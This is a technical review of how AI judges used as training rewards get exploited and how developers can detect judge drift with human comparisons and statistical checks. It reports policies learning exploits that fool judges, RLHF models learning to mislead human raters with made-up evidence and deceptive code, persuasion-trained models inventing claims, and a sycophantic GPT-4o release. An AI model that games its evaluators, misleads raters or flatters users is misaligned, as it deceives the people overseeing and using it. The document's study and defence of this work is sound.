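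These figures are averages over many possible exploits. A policy often settles on one exploit, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the validation judge may then catch nearly every instance or almost none. A correlation measured on ordinary responses before training can indicate the risk, but it can't predict which of the two outcomes will occur.

### Exploits and judges that took no part in training

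gpt-oss-120b was not an independent evaluator in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It supplied the scores and reasoning from which the training judges learned, so its failure does not show how often an unrelated judge would fail.

GPT-4.1 is a better test because it wasn't used to train the judges or the policies. It used a different prompt and compared responses instead of scoring them one at a time, yet the exploit still worked on it. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share training data or methods, and the researchers report no Arena-Hard results with a judge from another company. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard-V2 than the Llama policy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

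Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested judges from other companies. A Qwen3-4B model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key and learned from those verdicts through DPO. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. After training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy did not improve. The table shows how often each judge accepted wrong answers in one of the three runs.

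| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

Zhou also reports how well each judge separated correct answers from wrong ones, which is enough to calculate the overall acceptance rate each would have given as a validation judge. Llama's would have risen from about 54% to 58%, and Gemma's from about 81% to 93%. With either judge, the policy would have appeared to be improving.

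The correlation formula predicts part of this transfer. Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between the errors of three of the judges after training. With a correlation of 0.33, the formula predicts that Llama would accept 57% of wrong answers after training and Gemma 84%. The prediction for Llama matches the observed rate, but Gemma accepted 92%, so correlation alone does not account for all of the transfer to Gemma.

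*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found much weaker transfer. Wang used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of maths problems, with frozen judges that had no answer key. Llama-3.2-3B, which was not used in those runs, then graded wrong answers that Qwen2.5 judges had accepted. Wang's transfer scale is 0 if a judge accepts these answers no more often than it accepted wrong answers before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them.

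Exploits found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly transferred, scoring 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Exploits found against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, but some of the answers in the 7-billion-parameter results were correct and the marking program had misread them.

The policy could also exploit some judges more deeply than others of similar size. On the same scale, the training judges themselves, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reached 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

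Wang's results and those of Liu and colleagues suggest that exploits found against better judges may transfer more readily to other judges. A weak judge accepts many responses that other judges would reject, so the policy can succeed with an exploit that works only on that judge. A better judge rejects most of those responses, and the exploits that still work may also fool other judges. This is a hypothesis, because neither study varied the training judge's quality alone.

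If exploits that work on the strong training judge are more likely to deceive the panel too, the exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured would understate the true rates more for that judge than for the weak one. Their panel, which used judges from several companies, still detected many exploits that worked on the weak judge.

### Different families, panels and new instructions

Choosing a validation judge from another model family removes the most obvious source of shared errors, but larger sources often remain. In Kohli's tests of whether one sentence implies another, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Sharing a family made more difference on a test of response preferences,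 where it added 0.11 to the correlation. Developers can measure the correlation on a few hundred responses with human labels, which is safer than assuming that judges from different companies make different errors.

A panel of judges has the same limitation. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote on every dataset. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human labellers provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models did.

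Zhou explains why even a strict panel can fail. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others. Each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 26% of the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3) = 0.26$$

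The correlation between any two judges' errors in this example is 0.36, within the range Zhou measured. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three judges accept 51% of them. In Zhou's experiment, a panel that required agreement from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, averaged over three runs.

Using the panel as the training judge raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A separate Qwen3-14B judge, which had never contributed to the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. This judge belonged to the same family as one panel member, but the result still shows that an exploit that works on several judges can become more effective against another.

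Rewriting the grading prompt did not get gpt-oss-120b to detect the exploit in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The original prompt already told judges to look for responses written to deceive them and to give such responses very low scores. After finding the exploit, the researchers changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, and added rules aimed at it. They recommend ensembles of judges and adversarial training, in which a judge learns from attempts to deceive it, but they tested neither.

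Kohli also found that rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the correlation between judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

In Zhou's maths experiments, the Qwen3-4B judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own solution before using the policy's answer, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain. The judge could solve most of the problems, but seeing a proposed answer had influenced its verdict.

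This method needs a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that the judge can match exactly. In programming, where many solutions are correct, the method reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the selected programs from 38 to 23 percentage points. It slightly increased the overestimate by a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended tasks. Arena-Hard-V2's prompt for technical questions already has the judge write its own answer before evaluating the others, yet Liu and colleagues' policy from pairwise training still scored 86.2% on those questions. When there is no single correct answer to match, the judge still has to decide which response is better, and misleading text can influence that decision.

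### Reading the responses

Reading a sample of responses revealed what both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had missed. If a fraction *p* of responses contains an exploit that a reader would recognise, the chance of finding at least one among *n* random responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Someone who reads 50 responses has a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 5% of the policy's output, but only a 39% chance if it appears in 1%. They would need to read about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer exploit. In Liu and colleagues' case, reading a few would have been enough, because the policy used its strategy in almost every response.

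The sudden rise in gpt-oss-120b's scores after step 700 would also have been a good reason to inspect the responses. A developer can compare responses from just before and just after such a jump without knowing what kind of exploit to expect. A jump is not proof of reward hacking, since a policy can also learn a useful skill quickly.

Reading answers without working through them is less effective when an exploit resembles honest work. One of Wang's policies answered a question about how many pictures three children had drawn. It correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Zhou found that, after training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than before and clearly laid out, with errors only in the arithmetic. A reader who checks only for strange or evasive text would approve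 such answers, and would have to work through the problem to find the mistake.

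## Measuring judge drift with human A/B comparisons

Developers can find an exploit by reading a few responses. But to measure how far a judge's verdicts have moved from people's preferences, they need human labels on enough response pairs to tell a real change from chance, and a study design that shows what changed.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a fixed judge losing agreement with the standard people want it to apply, as the cases it evaluates change. In their experiment, AI judges rated e-commerce chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. An automatic tool could revise the judge's prompt at scheduled points, including after items 163 and 265. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations after item 214, so the prompt stayed the same for about 50 items before and after the change.

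For one judge based on GPT-5.4-nano, the average error rose from 0.37 points before the change to 0.66 after it. The judge's error with the revised prompt was 58% lower than with the original prompt before the change, but 12% higher afterwards. The revisions may have fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations, although Kleinkop and colleagues say they have not established this.

### Separating the causes of drift

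Agreement can fall between two measurements because the judge changed, the task changed (new prompts or new standards among labelers), or the policy moved to responses that the judge misgrades. Each comparison in the table varies one of these and holds the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The judge changed | Rescore old labelled pairs with today's judge |
| People's standards changed | Ask people to relabel old pairs without seeing the old labels |
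| The prompts changed | Have the same saved models answer old and new prompts, then compare the judge's agreement with people on each set |
| The policy's responses changed | Have an earlier and the current checkpoint answer the same prompts, then compare the judge's agreement with people on each set |

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes the first comparison in detail. Before monitoring starts, developers set aside an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that they use for nothing else. Because the items and labels stay the same, the judge's scores on them can change only if the judge changes.

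Developers should count changed verdicts as well as agreement. A judge can agree with people on 240 of 300 anchor pairs in both March and June even if 40 of its verdicts changed, 20 from disagreement to agreement and 20 the other way. Developers should also track pairwise verdicts where they can, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

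An unchanged result on the anchor set shows that the judge treats old responses as it did before, but it may still misgrade new ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of new responses separately from that of new questions. They finetuned judges on pairs of answers to olympiad-style maths problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Some judges learned from answers by older, weaker models and others from answers by newer, stronger ones.

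Nine judges, made by finetuning three base models with three training methods each, were trained on older models' answers. All nine were less accurate on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. At least part of this loss came from unfamiliarity with the newer answers, since judges finetuned on those answers did better on them in all nine cases. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

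New questions caused larger losses. When Singh and colleagues kept the same answering models but tested the judges on questions absent from their finetuning data, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 10.2 points. They measured accuracy against an answer key, so these results concern correctness rather than preference. No policy was being trained to raise the judges' scores, and such optimisation could make the losses from new responses much larger.

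Agreement can also appear to fall because the first measurement was too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored code quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched human experts' scores exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. A team that measured the judge on the small set one month and the full set the next would have seen agreement fall by 28 percentage points, even though the judge had not drifted.

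Tuning and testing on the same items inflated the first figure. It is also imprecise, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. For the second figure, people scored only the 15 directories in the tuning set, and a model calibrated against their scores scored the other 39. If the 54 include the tuning set, the judge matched about 16 of those 39 scores, or 41%, but some of the mismatches may be the calibrated model's errors.

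### Running the check

A human check of a policy in training can follow these steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind the policy will receive in use. Exclude any that developers used to train the policy or tune the judge.
2. Have the current checkpoint and an earlier one answer each prompt with the same sampling settings. The earlier one can be the starting model or the last checkpoint that passed a human check.
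3. Remove anything that identifies the model, and show the two responses side by side in random order.
4. Ask raters to pick the better response or declare a tie. Count a tie as half a win.
5. Give some of the pairs to at least three raters, who work independently.
6. Have the frozen judge compare exactly the same pairs, in both orders, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.
7. Collect a separate sample of pairs for finding exploits, and keep it out of all the averages.

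Developers can add a few pairs with known answers to check that raters can do the task. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) required an AI judge to distinguish Chinese essays written by people from essays written by a language model before it labelled anything. The judge was right on 22 of 24 single texts and all 24 topic-matched pairs, while the only human rater's best score was 75%. A rater who passes such a test can perceive the difference but may not share typical users' preferences. Persuasive responses can also mislead careful raters.

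Labeling more pairs usually improves the estimate more than adding raters per pair. With 900 labels, one label on each of 900 pairs gives a more precise win rate than three labels on each of 300, because the second plan covers fewer prompts. Part of the sample still needs several raters per pair, to measure how often people agree.

A fair estimate of the win rate, or of the judge's agreement with people, requires a random sample in which every pair has a known chance of selection. Rare exploits are easier to find in a separate sample of the pairs that the judge scored most in the policy's favour, or on which two judges disagreed. If an exploit appears in 1% of all pairs but 20% of the top-scored ones, 20 random pairs have an 18% chance of including it, while 20 top-scored pairs have a 99% chance.

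Selecting for high scores also selects for error, so the judge would look worse on the second sample than on random pairs even if it had not drifted.

Developers can combine the two aims by sampling some groups of pairs more heavily and then weighting each group's result by its true share of the total. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of ordinary pairs and 50% of disputed ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Its overall agreement is 81.5%. A sample with equal numbers from each group would give 67.5% without the weighting and 81.5% with it.

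*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a check of this kind in production. Each week, human raters review about 300 explanations of why a service recommended a title. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved at once, approved after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newly added titles. During a large online test, the judge stayed within its acceptable range every week, but the reviewers kept finding failure patterns that called for changes to the rubric. Those patterns would not necessarily have lowered the judge's agreement figures.

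### Rater agreement as a ceiling

People often disagree about which response is better, so developers usually treat the agreement between two raters as a ceiling for the judge. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the study that introduced MT-Bench found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. A judge that agrees with people 78% of the time is close to the ceiling if two raters agree 80% of the time, but well below it if they agree 95% of the time.

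The ceiling depends on which human labels the judge has to match. Suppose each rater independently gives the more common human preference on 89% of pairs. Two raters then agree on

$$0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 80\%$$

of pairs. A judge that always gave the more common preference would agree with a single rater 89% of the time, and with the majority of three raters about 97% of the time. A fair comparison sets the judge's agreement with one rater against another rater's agreement with that same person.

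*DART* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well a safety judge agrees with people, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On 200 cases, kappa was 0.66 between the judge and the human consensus, and 0.72 between the two human raters. The judge seems nearly as reliable as a person, though the true difference may be larger because a consensus is generally easier to match than one person's labels.

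The ceiling can also change during training. In the recommendation service, the judge's acceptable range widens when raters disagree more, so that difficult cases do not count against it. But a policy could learn to write responses that raters disagree about, and the wider range would then hide some of the judge's errors. Developers should therefore plot rater agreement alongside judge agreement.

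### The gap between judge and human win rates

Agreement counts the judge's errors but doesn't show whom they favour. For that, developers need the gap between the two win rates on the same *n* pairs:

$$G = W_{\text{judge}} - W_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i - h_i)$$

Here *j<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge prefers the current checkpoint's response in pair *i*, 0 if it prefers the earlier checkpoint's, and 0.5 for a tie. The human verdict *h<sub>i</sub>* is scored the same way. A positive gap means the judge overrates the current checkpoint relative to the earlier one.

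Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, call the expected value of this gap the *judge bias*. Ignoring ties, let *b* be the policy's true win rate, *p* the share of its wins that the judge recognises and *q* the share of its losses that the judge recognises. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{agreement} = p\,b + q\,(1-b)$$

Suppose people prefer the policy on 55% of pairs, and the judge correctly labels 90% of these wins and 70% of the losses. The judge then agrees with people on 81% of pairs but gives the policy a win rate of 63%, eight points above the human figure. If all its errors favoured the policy, the gap would be 19 points with agreement still at 81%. If half the errors favoured the policy and half went against it, the gap would be zero. Agreement can therefore stay constant while the policy learns to exploit the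 judge.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which it was 79% accurate. When they scored the ten best models with this key, the ranking was very different from the correct one. The same could happen with the checkpoints of one training run, which often differ by only a few points.

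The judge and the raters should assess the same pairs because much of the random variation then cancels. In the example with 81% agreement, the gap has a standard error of 2.5 points on 300 shared pairs. If the judge and the raters each assessed a different 300 pairs, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

### How many comparisons are enough

Most researchers choose a sample that has an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. To tell a win rate *p* from 50%, the number of comparisons is approximately

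$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

To tell one agreement rate, *p*₁, from another, *p*₂, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

| Difference to detect | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Win rate of 70% rather than 50% | about 47 |
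| Win rate of 60% rather than 50% | about 190 |
| Win rate of 55% rather than 50% | about 780 |
| Fall in agreement from 80% to 70% | about 290 per checkpoint |
| Fall in agreement from 80% to 75% | about 1,090 per checkpoint |

Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 comparisons, so a single check costs at least $780 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. If a fifth of pairs are ties, about 630 comparisons are enough. Halving the gap between the win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

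Human comparisons with few pairs can miss large effects. Qian ran two rounds of blind human comparisons, with 24 and 16 pairs, and calculated that they could detect only preferences of 85% or stronger. In one round, the rater picked the supposedly better text 8 times out of 16, which is consistent with no preference but also with a true preference of 70%.

Detecting a change in the gap also takes a fairly large sample. With 300 pairs at each of two checkpoints and the error rates from the earlier example, a check has 80% power to detect a rise of about ten points. It would probably detect the rise from 8 to 19 points but could easily miss a rise from 8 to 13.

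### Checking repeatedly

These sample sizes assume a single test. If developers draw new pairs at each of ten checkpoints and test each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, which gives each test a 0.5% level. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,330 comparisons instead of 780.

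Short windows of recent labels have the same problem. Kleinkop and colleagues tested a rule that revises the judge's prompt whenever its average error over the last 20 or 50 labels reaches a threshold. With the shorter window and the stricter threshold, two revision methods had overall errors of 0.49 and 0.47, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 when revisions followed a fixed schedule. The test was small and exploratory, and correct human labels arrived immediately after every item.

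A false alarm in that system leads only to an unnecessary revision, but stopping a training run is much more disruptive. If a judge agrees with humans on 80% of pairs overall, a window of 20 pairs will show 70% agreement or less about a fifth of the time.

Sequential tests let developers check the results after every label without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* uses one called an e-process. To test whether the current checkpoint is worse than the earlier one, developers could start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.2 each time a rater prefers the earlier checkpoint's response and by 0.8 each time the rater prefers the current one's. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs.

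If people prefer the earlier checkpoint 60% of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 150 comparisons on average. A larger decline triggers the alarm sooner, so developers don't have to guess its size in advance to fix a sample size. Setting the multipliers closer to 1 speeds up detection of small declines but slows detection of large ones.

*Who Drifted* runs one such test on a system's new outputs and another on the anchor set. An alarm on the new outputs alone points to a change in the system, while an alarm on the anchor set shows that the judge has changed.

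### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human labels to correct the average of a large number of AI verdicts. Suppose a judge has compared 10,000 pairs and people have also labelled a random 300 of them. With *N* = 9,700 pairs that only the judge has seen and *n* = 300 that both have seen, the estimated human win rate is

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k - j_k)$$

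The first term is the judge's win rate on the large set. The second is the gap with its sign reversed, which removes the judge's bias. If the judge's win rate is 64% on the 9,700 pairs, and the win rate on the other 300 is 63% from the judge and 55% from people, the estimate is 64 − (63 − 55) = 56%.

Dorner and colleagues give the variance of this estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat W) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-j)}{n}$$

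In the example, the standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the 300 human labels alone. Getting to 2.5 with human labels alone would take about 390 of them. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the second term, so judging another million pairs would hardly reduce it.

A refined version averages this estimate with the plain human average, using the weights that give the lowest variance. Here it puts about 62% of the weight on the corrected estimate, which makes the result as precise as about 480 human labels would be alone, instead of 300. With the right weights, the refined version is never less precise than human labels alone, whereas the basic version can be if the judge is poor.

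The basic formula works only if people label a random sample. Adding the top-scored or disputed pairs to the 300 would make the correction too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a fixed sampling scheme, and it develops an extension for cases where earlier results influence which models people compare next.

### Why a drifting judge saves few human labels

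The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for win-or-lose verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

even with unlimited AI verdicts. If the two checkpoints are equally good and the judge's errors favour neither, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. The table applies the formula to the 780 comparisons needed to detect a win rate of 55%.

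| Judge's agreement with people | Largest multiplier | Human labels needed instead of 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3 | about 150 |
| 90% | 2.8 | about 280 |
| 80% | 1.6 | about 500 |
| 70% | 1.2 | about 660 |
| 60% | 1.04 | about 750 |

A fall in agreement from 90% to 70% more than doubles the number of human labels needed. A number of labels that was enough to detect drift at the start of training may therefore be too small once the judge has drifted.

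Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers models that are better than their judge. If the judge's agreement with the reference standard is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the value of human labels. For example, if a policy wins 85% of its comparisons, a rule that always declared it the winner would be right 85% of the time but provide no information. A judge that is right 80% of the time does worse than this rule, so its verdicts can add only limited information.

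The theorem often doesn't apply to comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, where the win rate may be 55% and the judge's agreement 80%. The general limit from ρ still applies, and the table shows that it exceeds two only when agreement is above about 85%. Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below two when GPT-4 judged each of the six models in MT-Bench. On MMLU, the multiplier for win-or-lose verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judge evaluated a stronger model.

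### The Evaluator Stress Test

Human labels are expensive, so Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) tried to predict a decline before raters could notice it, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They trained Llama models on four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations. Combining the tasks with two model sizes, two training methods and two fixed judges gave 32 conditions, and they saved ten checkpoints in each. Three raters labelled each of 1,200 response pairs.

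In the summarisation runs with DPO, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The alarm sounded when the fall in correlation exceeded the average fall during a calibration period by more than two standard deviations:

$$\Delta\rho > \mu + 2\sigma$$

This happened at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4, after a fall of 0.15, and at checkpoint 3 for Llama, after a fall of 0.12. Akter and colleagues define the lead time as the number of checkpoints between the alarm and the point where the policy's human win rate drops below 50%. The median lead time was three checkpoints, and the middle half of cases ranged from two to four.

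The stress test itself looks for responses that score well because of their format. Akter and colleagues rewrote each response five times with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping its length within 5%. They also rewrote it five times with different content but the same format, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information. The test compares the average loss of score from each kind of change:

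$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a response scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 7.1 and its reworded versions average 7.7, the losses are 0.9 and 0.3, and *G* is 0.75. The test flags any response above 0.6.

The full system combines this test, the correlation alarm and a check for invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged responses that people also considered exploits) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits that the system flagged). These figures match a single condition, the smaller Llama model trained on summarisation with DPO and GPT-4. A separate table gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the whole study. At the whole-study rates, in a set of 1,000 responses with 171 exploits, the system would correctly flag about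 129 exploits, miss about 42 and raise about 51 false alarms. Without the format and content test, precision fell to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%.

The evidence for early warning is weaker than these results suggest. If the 1,200 labelled pairs were spread evenly, each checkpoint in each condition would have fewer than four, but distinguishing a correlation of 0.84 from one of 0.61 with 80% power takes about 63 independent responses at each checkpoint. The timing is also hard to interpret. Both alarms came at checkpoint 3 or 4, but the stated procedure reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during them.

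Both kinds of rewrite had to pass an automatic check that they kept the original meaning, so the "content" changes mostly measure the judge's sensitivity to wording, not to quality. Akter and colleagues also state that *G* lies between 0 and 1, but it falls outside that range if one kind of rewrite raises the score. One of their examples has a format value of 0.31 and a content value of −0.12, which would make *G* about 1.6.

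The test also misses most exploits that don't depend on format. Akter and colleagues built three sets of 150 responses with such exploits and measured the share that each method caught.

| Kind of exploit | Format and content test | Correlation with human labels | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
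| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

For the last three kinds, nearly all of the detection came from comparing the judge with people. Akter and colleagues say their system needs no regular human labels after calibration, but they do not explain how it could track the judge's correlation with people at later checkpoints without those labels.

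## Where human comparisons mislead

Human labels reveal a judge's errors only when the raters do not make the same errors. Raters, like AI judges, overrate some kinds of response, and a policy can learn to produce more of those. It may then win human A/B comparisons without writing better responses.

### Approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness on two tasks that have known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. Thirty-five experienced readers rated the first task, and ten students who knew Python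 rated the second. They graded responses one at a time rather than comparing pairs.

The researchers trained question-answering policies against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' responses. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

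| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the persuasiveness of wrong answers directly.

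The raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a rater wrote. On the reading task, the trained policies' answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

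### The dispute over the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut off each story after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

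Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

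*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that such truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check it.

The measurements of the raters still hold, because the raters had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces a policy that misleads raters this way. It suggests that the policy learned to persuade because it had little chance of being right, much as Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judge only on hard problems. The programming result is less affected, since the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or recruit new raters.

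*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the models went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps. Persuasion and accuracy can also conflict without further training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. In one of the paper's studies, GPT-4.5's claims were accurate 56% of the time with that prompt and 70% with other prompts.

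### What raters reward

Longer answers tend to win human votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some of this preference may be for the extra content, so researchers try to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare anonymous models. The analysis controls for which model wrote each response and for a range of other features. An advantage of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 52.6%. The same advantage was associated with 8% higher odds for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. These effects are small on a single vote, but a reward model trained on many such votes can learn them.

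Citations can impress people even when they support nothing. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that users favoured responses with more irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as strongly as responses with more supporting ones (0.29). Wen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people approved flawed responses that sounded assertive.

People also like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined being the person most people blamed for a conflict, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted that AI more. They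 were also 28% less willing to repair the imagined conflicts and 10% less willing to repair the real ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

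The offline evaluations generally looked good before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and examining their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release checks measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

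The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

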